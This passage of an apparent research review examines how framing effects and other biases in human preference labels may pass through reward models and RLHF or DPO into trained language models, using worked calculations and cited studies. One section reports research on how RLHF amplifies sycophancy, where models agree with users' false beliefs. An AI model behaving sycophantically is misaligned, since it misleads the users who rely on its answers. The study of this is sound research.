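The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The idea of constructed preferences comes from research on decision-making, including Tversky and Kahneman's. Someone who hears about a 90% survival rate may think mainly about recovery, while someone who hears about 10% mortality may think about death. Both people form real judgments, but they base them on different considerations.

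Ghafouri and colleagues would treat each type differently. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. For constructed preferences, they would improve how developers collect judgments, and for measurement artifacts, they would correct the task or screen the annotators. They would use only genuine preferences as ordinary training data.

They also warn that none of these consistency checks can detect when annotators understand the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each applies her own reading consistently, their disagreement may be mistaken for a difference in values.

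The sorting of the 44 cases into types is less reliable than the types themselves. The researchers classed a case as a non-attitude mainly when they could not think of a reason to prefer a high or low score. This rule nearly guaranteed that greetings, thanks and similar remarks would be classed as non-attitudes, and all 18 such cases were. But annotators may have had other reasons for their scores. One annotator scored a polite "You're welcome" reply 100 once and 50 another time. PRISM participants scored replies during a conversation, so the annotator may have been judging the advice that came before it. The researchers classified only inconsistent cases, so the 57% figure for non-attitudes does not apply to labels in general.

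These 44 cases show that some people's scores vary widely even when the wording is identical, so the variation is not a framing effect.

### Carelessness, noise and the flipped majorities

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the annotators' inconsistency, because the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and score clear-cut items consistently. They add that it varies with the content and wording of the prompt, which they would not expect from carelessness alone. This second argument is weak, since people may well pay less attention to "Hello" than to a question about politics.

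Age, education, politics and several psychological measures explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency among PluriHarms annotators. The topic of a prompt mattered more than who scored it. A developer therefore could not fix the inconsistency just by recruiting a different kind of annotator.

A more technical objection is that developers can already deal with noisy labels, for instance by extending the Bradley-Terry model to estimate a separate reliability for each annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single model of noise would blur the differences between the four types of response, and that the errors they found lean in one direction.

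The first reply is persuasive on framing, because a reliability estimate can describe an annotator who chooses almost at random but not one whose preference depends on how the request is worded. The statistical model would need a term for the wording, so the developer would have to record how each request was worded. Averaging over more annotators would not help either if the wording pushed most of them the same way.

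The second reply depends on another measure. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the team calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected for the same number of her scores drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The team then simulated majority votes by groups of five annotators, counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Removing the less consistent half of the annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

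The ratio never compares two wordings of the same request, so this result does not measure framing. It may not measure instability either. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from harmless to very harmful. An annotator who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 has high variance within the theme, while one who scores them all 90 has none. The first annotator may have read more carefully, but she counts as less consistent. Her average score is also lower, so the measure itself could produce the link between inconsistency and leniency.

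Some of the verdicts would also have changed by chance. When opinion on a prompt is almost evenly split, two groups of five drawn from the same people will often reach different majorities. In the simulation, keeping only the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The team acknowledges that it is still unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

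Both datasets also contain scores for single items, not the comparisons used in most preference training. A comparison may cancel some effects of wording. If an alarming request lowers an annotator's opinion of both answers by 10 points, she still prefers the same one. Wording changes a comparison only when it affects one answer more than the other. Loss wording might make advice to gamble more attractive, for example, but none of the prompts in these analyses compares gains with losses.

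### Changing the question

Survey researchers have known for decades that the wording of a question can change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Not allowing the advertisements amounts to forbidding them, but people answer the two versions differently. Wording affects answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones, and many annotation questions ask for opinions. The study applies this research to training data and concludes that how developers collect labels affects how well the resulting models perform.

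In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment on the annotation question. Participants first learned a game in which a van crosses a grid to reach a destination worth 50 points. Each move subtracts one or two points, a coin adds one, a roadblock subtracts one, and hitting a sheep subtracts 50 and ends the game. They then saw pairs of short paths, usually three moves long, and picked one from each pair.

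The researchers wanted to know which of two theories better described these choices. According to the partial-return theory, people prefer the path that earns more points. According to the regret theory, they prefer the path that falls less far short of the best possible play, where

regret = best possible score from the start − (points earned on the path + best possible score from where it ends)

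Suppose one path collects coins and scores −1, and the van can then earn at most 40 more points. Another path scores −3, and the van can then earn at most 44 more. The first path is better by partial return, since −1 is more than −3. The second is better by regret, since it can lead to a final score of 41 instead of 39.

A control group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" Two other groups answered questions chosen to elicit labels that matched one theory or the other. The table shows how often the labels matched the intended theory.

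| Reworded question | Intended theory | Match in the control group | Match with the reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points, a statistically significant change. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because the control group's choices already matched regret fairly well.

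The evidence for the 10-point change is weaker than it may appear from the number of labels. Each group had only nine people, who produced more than 430 usable labels between them, and the significance tests do not account for the tendency of one person's labels to be alike. If two of the nine had always picked the path with more points, while the other seven behaved like the control group, the match would have risen by about 10 points without any effect of the question.

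The team also removed 33 of the 60 people they recruited, for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. They did this after assigning participants to a question, and removed between 50% and 59% of each group. The remaining groups may therefore have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

The result is also not a framing effect in the strict sense. "Immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" mean different things, so a participant can answer the two questions differently without being inconsistent. But developers do not always consider such differences when they choose their questions. An annotator asked which answer is "more helpful" may judge by different criteria from one asked which answer she "prefers", even if the developer treats both labels as the same kind of preference.

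The effect of a question can be hard to predict. In a follow-up experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, and asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider both the points earned and where the van ended up. The labels moved significantly toward regret, which is a different theory in a game with random outcomes, but not toward the theory that combines points and final position.

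Giving participants more information had a larger effect than rewording the question. In an experiment with about 40 people per group, the researchers displayed the points earned on each path, without telling anyone to use them. Agreement with partial return was 75.3%, compared with 48.6% in the control group. Displaying the regret figures raised agreement with the regret theory from 55.9% to 75.8%. Compared with the effect of rewording, this is stronger evidence that the design of a labeling task can affect the labels.

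### Instructions and response formats

Developers often give annotators instructions meant to keep superficial features from influencing their choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public preference dataset, told annotators to focus on the substance of the answers. A language model then classified the reasons that annotators wrote for their choices. Only 5.9% of the reasons mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned agreement with the user's views, while 90.1% mentioned qualities close to helpfulness. The paper took this as a sign that the guidance had worked.

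Without a group that did not receive this guidance, the figures cannot show what it changed. Written reasons also reveal only the influences that annotators notice and are willing to report. An annotator swayed by the word "die" might sincerely write that she preferred the answer because it was more complete. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which annotators did not notice when the researchers had swapped their preferences, which is a reason to doubt such reports.

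Annotators' beliefs about the purpose of their labels can also affect how they label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their behavior when they thought their responses would train an AI system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they considered desirable. Two developers could therefore get different labels for the same question and answers if only one of them explained what the labels were for.

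The format in which annotators give their judgments may also affect what they prefer. An annotator might give the first of two answers 5 points and the second 4, then prefer the second in a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) measures how often this happens by converting each pair of ratings into a ranking and checking whether it matches the annotator's direct choice. Psychologists have observed similar reversals since the early 1970s, when Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people sometimes chose one gamble over another but put a higher value on the one they had rejected.

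The evidence is mixed on whether ratings or comparisons are more reliable. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) cites earlier work in which preferences varied less between annotators than ratings did. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a study by Kreutzer and colleagues that found that comparisons did not improve agreement. Even perfect agreement would not rule out framing effects, because every annotator could prefer the cautious answer under gain wording and the risky answer under loss wording.

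### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown annotators the same pair of model answers under gain and loss wording to see whether their preferences change. Zhang and colleagues' raters did not know how the prompts had been worded, so their ratings cannot show how the wording would have affected them.

An experiment to fill this gap could use requests like one from a user who has 600 diseased fruit trees and must choose between two treatments. The first will save exactly 200 trees. The second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving none. Half of the annotators would see the outcomes described as trees saved, and the other half as trees lost. Everyone would compare the same two answers, one recommending the certain treatment and the other the gamble.

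The answers would need to be equally long and well written, and each would have to mention both the trees saved and the trees lost. Otherwise, annotators might prefer one because it matched the wording of the request. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar approach to study a different question, whether certain words influence people's preferences. It compared pairs of texts that were as similar as possible in content and length, but with more of those words in one version.

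The main result would be a framing gap for labels, which is the difference between the two wordings in how often annotators prefer the cautious answer. Each annotator should see many scenarios, half in each wording, but never both versions of the same one. The cautious answer should appear first in half of the scenarios. Repeating a few scenarios would show how much an annotator's labels vary even when the wording stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

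The study would need about 390 labels for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap around an even split, if every label came from a different person. About 95 would be enough for a 20-point gap. Collecting several labels from each person would change these numbers, and the analysis would have to account for it. The study would also need dozens of scenarios, because the gap may vary between them, as it does in tests of models. The researchers should decide in advance whom to exclude, and report the results with and without those people.

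Additional groups could help explain any gap:

- One group would read requests that give both the number saved and the number lost. If the gap shrank, incomplete descriptions would account for part of it.
- Another would learn that a computer had chosen the wording at random. If the gap shrank, annotators had probably been inferring something about what the user wanted.
- A third would score each answer separately instead of comparing them, to test whether comparisons cancel some of the effect.
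- A fourth would receive an instruction to ignore whether the request described the outcomes positively or negatively.

The annotation question can also be worded as a gain or a loss. A study could ask some annotators which answer's advice would "do more good" and others which answer's advice would "do less harm". Varying the wording of the question separately from that of the request would show which has the larger effect, and whether the two effects add up when both use loss wording.

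The annotators should also make some of the decisions themselves, in scenarios they have not labeled. If their own choices showed the usual gap of 20 to 35 points but their labels showed almost none, people would seem to be less sensitive to framing when they judge advice than when they make a decision.

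## How a framing effect in labels could reach a trained model

An annotator's choice affects a chatbot's advice in two steps. The developer first fits a reward model to the labels, then trains the language model to score well on it. Both steps follow simple formulas, so we can calculate what each would do to a framing effect. The worked examples below are calculations rather than measurements, and they use people's choices in framing experiments in place of labels that nobody has collected.

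### From labels to rewards

Suppose a user describes the disease problem and asks what to do, and annotators compare an answer recommending the sure option with one recommending the gamble. If they split as the students did in 1981, 72% will prefer the cautious answer under gain wording and 22% will prefer it under loss wording.

Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, the best-fitting difference in reward equals the log-odds of the labels. The cautious answer therefore scores ln(0.72/0.28) ≈ 0.94 higher than the other under gain wording, and 1.27 lower under loss wording. A reward model that conditions on the request's wording will learn both differences, which accurately describe the annotators' choices.

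Another reward model might give the answers the same scores under either wording, for example because it saw too few such requests to pick up the pattern. It then fits the overall split, which depends on how many requests used each wording:

- Half gain, half loss: 47% prefer the cautious answer, and the reward difference is ln(0.47/0.53) ≈ −0.12.
- 80% gain, 20% loss: 0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 22% = 62% prefer it, and the difference is ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ +0.49.

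This reward model has no framing gap, but the wording of the requests still influences it. With the same annotators, it slightly favors the gamble in the first case and clearly favors caution in the second. A developer who happened to collect requests about survival rates would get a more cautious adviser than one who collected requests about death rates.

### From rewards to behavior

In the second step, the developer looks for the model that maximizes

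average reward − τ × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting ones. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the known solution to this problem. The trained model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/τ), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers, the rescaling cancels out, which leaves

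new log-odds = starting log-odds + (difference in reward) / τ

If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, its log-odds are zero, and at τ = 1 the trained model reproduces the annotators' split exactly, including the 50-point gap. A larger τ keeps the model closer to even odds and shrinks the gap, while a smaller τ lets the reward move the model further from even odds.

The table shows this for three possible sets of labels. The first copies the 1981 choices. The second uses the 63% and 41% from the meta-analysis of similar experiments that Kühberger summarizes. The third copies the choices of DeKay's participants, who read complete descriptions of both options and chose the sure option 75% and 65% of the time. Each cell gives the trained model's rate of cautious answers under gain and loss wording, and the framing gap in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

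| τ | Labels 72% / 22% | Labels 63% / 41% | Labels 75% / 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% / 35%, gap 27 | 57% / 45%, gap 11 | 63% / 58%, gap 6 |
| 1 | 72% / 22%, gap 50 | 63% / 41%, gap 22 | 75% / 65%, gap 10 |
| 0.5 | 87% / 7%, gap 80 | 74% / 33%, gap 42 | 90% / 78%, gap 12 |
| 0.1 | 100% / 0%, gap 100 | 99.5% / 2.6%, gap 97 | 100% / 100%, gap under 1 |

In the first two columns, the majority prefers a different answer under each wording. A small τ makes the model give the majority's answer almost every time, so even an ordinary human gap of 22 points grows to 97. In the third column, most annotators prefer the cautious answer under both wordings. As τ shrinks, the gap widens slightly and then disappears, because the model becomes almost certain to recommend caution either way. The difference in log-odds between the wordings grows in all three cases, since it equals the annotators' difference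 divided by τ.

If a model initially gives every response the same probability, lowering τ has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature. Unlike the temperature, which a user can change, the effect of τ becomes part of the model.

Experiments often use values of τ below 1. Xiao and colleagues trained models with τ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and other work discussed below used 0.04. If training reached the solution in the formula, such values would turn most slight majorities in the labels into near-certainties in the model's answers. With no penalty, a model trained on labels that favor one answer by 51% to 49% would always give that answer.

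The same relationship holds for direct preference optimization (DPO). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that the trained model implies a reward for each answer, equal to τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its starting probability. Rearranging that definition gives the formula above. A framing effect in the labels can therefore still reach the model when DPO replaces RLHF.

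### A starting model that already has a gap

A model rarely starts out even, because it may have picked up a framing effect from its training text. The next table applies the formula at τ = 1 to four starting models. The middle column uses the rewards that depend on wording (+0.94 and −1.27), and the last column uses the reward that does not, which comes from an equal mix of wordings (−0.12).

| Starting rate of cautious answers (gain / loss) | After training, reward depends on wording | After training, reward ignores wording |
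|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50%, gap 0 | 72.0% / 22.0%, gap 50.0 | 47.0% / 47.0%, gap 0 |
| 60% / 40%, gap 20 | 79.4% / 15.8%, gap 63.6 | 57.1% / 37.2%, gap 19.9 |
| 40% / 60%, gap −20 | 63.2% / 29.7%, gap 33.4 | 37.2% / 57.1%, gap −19.9 |
| 99% / 99%, gap 0 | 99.6% / 96.5%, gap 3.1 | 98.9% / 98.9%, gap 0 |

A starting gap in the usual direction adds to the gap from the labels, and a starting gap in the opposite direction offsets part of it. The gaps add exactly in log-odds but not in percentage points, so gaps of 20 and 50 points combine to 63.6 points, not 70.

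The last column matters most for removing a framing effect. A reward that ignores wording doesn't widen the gap, but it leaves the existing gap almost unchanged. Cleaning the labels would therefore not remove the effect from a model that learned it from books and web pages. To remove it, the reward would have to favor the gamble more under gain wording than under loss wording, which is the opposite of the human pattern.

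The last row shows that the labels have little effect on a confident starting model, at least for moderate τ. At τ = 0.5 the same model would end up with a gap of 11 points. Xiao and colleagues found that confident starting points are common. When they sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model's relative probability for one of the two was usually close to 0 or 1, perhaps because a longer answer has a much lower probability than a shorter one. The model may be less confident about what to recommend, since thousands of differently worded answers can recommend the same thing.

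### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that annotators judge advice the way students made choices, which no one has tested. It also assumes enough labels to estimate each split exactly, a reward model flexible enough to fit those splits, and training that continues until it reaches the best solution. Real training often stops well before that point, which limits amplification. Finally, the calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in what they recommend, so nothing else affects their scores.

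With free text, many answers with different scores can make the same recommendation, and the recommendation with the higher average score is not always the one that training makes more likely. Suppose every cautious answer scores 1, while 95% of the answers recommending the gamble score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually persuasive, score 3. The cautious answers score higher on average (1 against 0.15). At τ = 1, training raises the log-odds of a cautious answer by 0.33. At τ = 0.5, it lowers them by 1.05, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few persuasive answers. A smaller τ can therefore reverse an effect as well as enlarge it.

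Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the same chain, from labels to reward to behavior, for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when the belief is false. An annotator who favors agreement prefers whichever side the user takes. Collecting requests from users on both sides does not cancel out this preference, because the reward model can learn that agreement itself is good. Likewise, an even mix of gain and loss wording would not remove a framing effect from a reward model that takes the wording into account.

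Shapira and colleagues also tested part of the chain. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored the replies with public reward models. In roughly 30% to 40% of cases, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the kept reply was sycophantic more often on questions where the reward favored agreement and less often on the others.

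This is good evidence for the second step, since the reward difference predicted which way behavior would move. It is weaker evidence for the first step, because Shapira and colleagues did not collect labels or train reward models on biased and unbiased versions of them. Their proof also shows that the average reward can favor correction even when most labels favor agreement. This can happen when annotators mildly prefer agreement in most pairs but strongly reject it in a few, because log-odds grow very large as a split approaches unanimity.

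### Do reward models respond to the wording of a request?

A framing gap can pass through the reward model only if the model's scores depend on how the request is worded. The most direct evidence comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which studied ten publicly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. The study repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

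The researchers used a published list that rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). For each reward model, they compared how steeply the score changed with the rating among positive words and among negative words.

| Question | Result | Models showing it |
|---|---|---|
| "Greatest thing ever" | Scores change more steeply among positive words | 8 of 10 |
| "Best thing ever" | Scores change more steeply among positive words | 9 of 10 |
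| "Worst thing ever" | Scores change more steeply among negative words | 5 of 10 |

The reversal for "worst" holds on average, but only half of the models show it. Christian and colleagues compare it to the result of an experiment in which people chose between two vacations. People paid more attention to good features when asked which one they preferred, and to bad features when asked which one to cancel.

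They also found that the reward models' ranking of answers to the "worst" question is not the reverse of their ranking for the "best" question. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. Much of this is reasonable, because a fragment of computer code is a bad answer to either question and an evasive reply suits both equally well.

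None of this is a framing effect in the strict sense, because "best" and "worst" ask for different things and should get different answers. The study does show that changing one word in a request can change which answers a reward model favors, so these models at least have the sensitivity the calculation requires. But all the answers were single tokens, and Christian and colleagues did not formally test framing in longer ones. They also suggest, but did not test, that asking annotators only which answer is better, never which is worse, may leave reward models less able to distinguish between bad answers.

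Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so its sensitivity to wording could come from that model rather than from the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models keep some of the original model's biases. The study used 27 positive questions of the "greatest thing" kind and 27 negative ones. On the positive questions, reward models built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built from Gemma did, while the Gemma ones ranked words about relationships higher. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The base models differed in the same way, and the difference persisted when the team trained new reward models from both on identical preference data.

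A framing effect in the base model could therefore reach the trained model through both the starting log-odds and the reward. To prove that the labels caused a framing gap in a reward model's scores, a developer would have to remove the influence of wording from the labels and find that the gap shrank.

Reward models also react to rewording in general. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered requests and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, and found that leading reward models often changed their ranking. In a reward model they trained in the usual way, paraphrasing lowered the share of correctly ranked pairs by about 5 percentage points for ordinary chat and 12 for safety questions. A framing test on a reward model would therefore need paraphrases within each frame, as tests of chatbots do.

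### Giving less weight to biased labels

If biased labels cause the problem, a developer could try to make them count for less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this through the rationality parameter β, which says how closely a label is assumed to follow the difference in reward:

P(annotator prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of 1 − reward of 2)))

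Developers normally use a single β for all labels, often 1. A single β cannot remove a bias, because the best-fitting reward difference is the log-odds of the labels divided by β. Halving β, for example, only doubles every reward difference, which has the same effect on the trained model as halving τ.

Horter and colleagues instead set β separately for each label. A second language model, the judge, reads the request, both answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability *D* that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label's β is then

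β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × (θ − *D*)))

where θ is a threshold and *k* controls how sharply β falls around it. In their main experiment, *k* was 30 and θ was 0.4, which works almost like a switch. A label with a 20% estimated chance of bias gets a β of 0.998, and one with a 60% chance gets 0.002.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to bring out cognitive biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy, but not framing. CogBias has about 30,000 questions covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to two answers, one correct and one biased. They generated the labels themselves instead of collecting them from human annotators, and by default gave each question three labels preferring the biased answer and one preferring the correct answer.

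The table shows how often models trained from Mistral-7B gave the correct answer to new CogBias questions. Before any of this training, Mistral-7B was correct 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) and random values did no better than a β of 1 at the three-to-one ratio. On BRU, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed and random values. That score was 8.3 points above the untrained model's, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. The method did not noticeably harm Mistral's performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

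The middle column shows amplification in an actual training run. A quarter of the labels favored the correct answer, but the trained model gave it only 1.8% of the time. With evenly split labels, the model stayed near its starting rate, close to the formula's prediction of no change. In the formula, a fall from 42.4% to 1.8% corresponds to a τ of about 0.3. The team set τ to 0.04, which would predict an even lower rate, but the formula does not apply exactly because the training algorithm normally rescales rewards and the runs were short.

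The method's results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. For BRU, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the more biased of two answers 98% of the time. For CogBias, a small Mistral model was right 82% of the time, after 20 labeled examples per bias were used to correct cases in which it was consistently wrong. The method beat the fixed β by more than 80 points on the 21 types of bias where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but improved results by at most one point on the four where the judge did little better than chance.

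Artificial labels also make the task easier than it would be in practice. Each question had a known correct answer, at least one label always supported it, and the final answers were single letters. Real annotators compare paragraphs that differ in many ways, so a preference that is biased about one feature may still be sound about another.

### Why no single label is the biased one

Horter and colleagues' approach suits errors that can be seen in a single judgment. In their example, a person reads a description of Linda, a former student activist, and judges it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. That judgment must be wrong, regardless of the person's other judgments.

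A framing effect is different because each judgment is acceptable by itself. An annotator may reasonably recommend saving 200 people for certain and also recommend gambling when 400 people would otherwise die. The judgments are inconsistent only when taken together, and a typical dataset never contains both from the same person.

The 1981 percentages show that a single label may not reveal whether the wording affected the choice. Suppose that everyone who would answer the two versions differently changes in the usual direction. Then 22% of people always choose the sure option, 28% always gamble, and 50% follow the wording. Of the 72% who choose the sure option under gain wording, 22 ÷ 72, or about 31%, would have chosen it under either wording. Their labels are identical to those of the other 69%, so even a perfect judge could give only the probability that the wording affected a particular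 label.

Following that probability would make the problem worse by reversing the framing effect instead of removing it. A judge that had learned the human pattern would flag cautious labels under gain wording and labels for the gamble under loss wording. With Horter and colleagues' settings, these labels would get almost no weight, so the minority labels would determine the reward. The reward model would then favor the gamble under gain wording and caution under loss wording. The splits of 72 to 28 and 78 to 22 are close to the three-to-one ratio in their experiment, where the minority labels prevailed, but that was the right outcome there because those labels were correct.

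A remedy for framing has to compare requests that are worded differently. One option is to include wording as a variable in the statistical model of the labels. The log-odds of preferring the cautious answer are then *a* + *b* under gain wording and *a* − *b* under loss wording, where *b* is the effect of wording. With the 1981 percentages, *a* is −0.16 and *b* is 1.11. The developer trains the language model on *a* alone. Unlike the simple average, *a* does not depend on how many requests used each wording. This method requires a record of each request's wording, and enough similar requests in both wordings to separate the effect of wording from that of the topic.

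Another option is to train the reward model to give similar scores to the original and a paraphrase of each request and answer, as Wu and colleagues did. This reduced the accuracy drop caused by paraphrasing from 5.0 to 1.4 points for ordinary chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 for safety questions, but barely helped with harder chat questions (6.6 to 6.4). It also lowered accuracy on unaltered questions by 2 to 6 points. Wu and colleagues did not include gain and loss versions of the same request among the paraphrases, but doing so should push the reward model toward equal scores for both.

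### Correct the preference or respect it?

These remedies assume that the influence of wording should be removed. Horter and colleagues defend that aim by assuming that people have true preferences that a bias can hide, and that a model should learn the preferences people would express without the bias. *Framing Matters* (2026) also treats sensitivity to framing as a problem to fix, and criticizes existing methods for addressing the symptoms rather than their causes inside the model.

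One objection is that a developer is being paternalistic if they override what people said because another language model advised it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but reply that they intervene only where decades of psychological research have shown that people choose less rationally. This reply is convincing for the Linda problem but less so for framing, because researchers still disagree about how much of the framing effect is an error.

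The true preference is also unclear. Averaging over the two wordings gives *a* = −0.16, a slight preference for the gamble, but this assumes that gain and loss wording distort judgment equally. DeKay's participants, who read complete descriptions, preferred the sure option about 70% of the time on average. The comparison is loose because they were different people in a different experiment, but it suggests that developers should give annotators both the number saved and the number lost instead of trying to calculate what they would have preferred.

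A developer could instead treat a preference that depends on wording as genuine. People may care about different things when a request draws attention to deaths, and a user's choice of words may reveal what matters to her. On this view, the developer should keep the difference between +0.94 and −1.27 but has no reason to enlarge it, because a trained model with a gap of 80 points would not reflect the preferences of annotators whose gap was 50.

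Preventing that takes care, because the trained model matches the labels only if τ is 1 and the starting model is even. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with one that rewards variety in the answers, so that the trained model's probabilities match the reward model's regardless of the starting model. In practice, a modified version reduced the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for a smaller model. Shapira and colleagues suggest lowering the reward just enough that training does not worsen the starting model's bias. Applied to framing, this correction would stop the gap from growing but would not remove the original gap. They derived it mathematically and have not tested it.

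Matching the annotators is also a poor way to respect users' preferences. If 28% of annotators prefer the gamble, a model that matches them will recommend it to a random 28% of users, regardless of what those users want.

Between these positions, a developer can try to model how people choose and keep only some of the influences on their choices. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested a version of this idea with simulated people who compared a robot's actions among pedestrians. When the simulated people followed prospect theory, a learner that assumed they averaged over outcomes chose worse actions than one that allowed for prospect theory, probably because it did not separate people's attitudes to risk from their dislike of collisions. The simpler learner did better when the simulated people did average over outcomes.

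Tung and colleagues include attitudes to risk among the things the robot should respect. To handle framing effects, a developer could keep those attitudes but fix the reference point, so that both versions of the disease problem count as gains or both count as losses. Someone would still have to choose between gains and losses, and given the 1981 students' attitudes to risk, that choice would determine whether the model recommends the cautious option or the gamble.

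The best argument for respecting the labels is that a user's wording is evidence about the user, but that argument fits the 1981 pattern poorly. An annotator who noticed that a user was worried would normally favor the cautious answer, whereas the students gambled more when they read about deaths. A defender could reply that someone who writes about deaths may find 400 certain deaths unacceptable. But the annotator is reacting to another person's words, and her reaction may reflect her own reading of them more than the user's values.

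Whether developers should correct any framing effect in real labels therefore depends partly on its direction. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, mentioning the chance of failure made models' advice more cautious, as a considerate adviser's might be. Developers would have some reason to keep the effect if annotators also became more cautious, but a stronger case for correcting it if annotators favored the gamble, as the students did.

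## What each stage of post-training does to framing effects

In theory, preference training can shrink, preserve or enlarge a framing effect, depending on the labels, the starting model and τ. Only experiments on trained models can show which happens in practice, and whether instruction tuning and reasoning training have the same effect.

### Three hypotheses and how to test them

If annotators' labels contain a framing effect, post-training might transmit it, adding an effect of about the same size to the model. It might dampen the effect, for instance because the reward model was trained on too few similar requests to learn the pattern. Or it might exaggerate the effect, as the formula predicts when τ is small.

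To tell these apart, a developer could train two models from the same starting point, one on the original labels and one on labels with the influence of wording removed. Any consistent difference between the two models' framing effects would come from wording's influence on the labels. The table assumes a framing effect of 0.9 log-odds in the labels, which would occur if annotators preferred the cautious answer 63% of the time under gain wording and 41% under loss wording.

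| Model's effect with original labels | Model's effect with corrected labels | Contribution of the labels | Hypothesis supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Transmits |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Dampens |
| 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 | Exaggerates |

The 0.5 that remains with corrected labels would come from the training text or from an earlier stage of post-training. The same design works for instruction tuning, with example answers in place of labels. Reasoning training often relies on automatic checks instead of human judgments, so the main question there is whether it enlarges or shrinks an effect the model already has.

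Researchers have mostly made a simpler comparison, testing a model before and after some stage of training. This shows the net change but not its cause. Suppose a base model recommends the sure option 98% of the time under gain wording and 90% under loss wording. Annotators prefer advice to take the risky option, and training on their labels lowers the log-odds of the sure option by 3 under both wordings. The model's rates fall to 71% and 31%, so its framing gap grows from 8 points to 40, even though the labels contain no framing effect.

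Measuring the effect in log-odds avoids this problem, since the difference stays at 1.7. But log-odds do not help if training only makes the model more decisive. Training that doubles all of a model's log-odds also doubles its framing effect, whatever the labels contain.

### Before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic comparison of pretrained models with their tuned versions, tested three biases but not gain-loss framing. The decoy effect occurs when adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better product more popular. Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over a gamble that is worth more on average.

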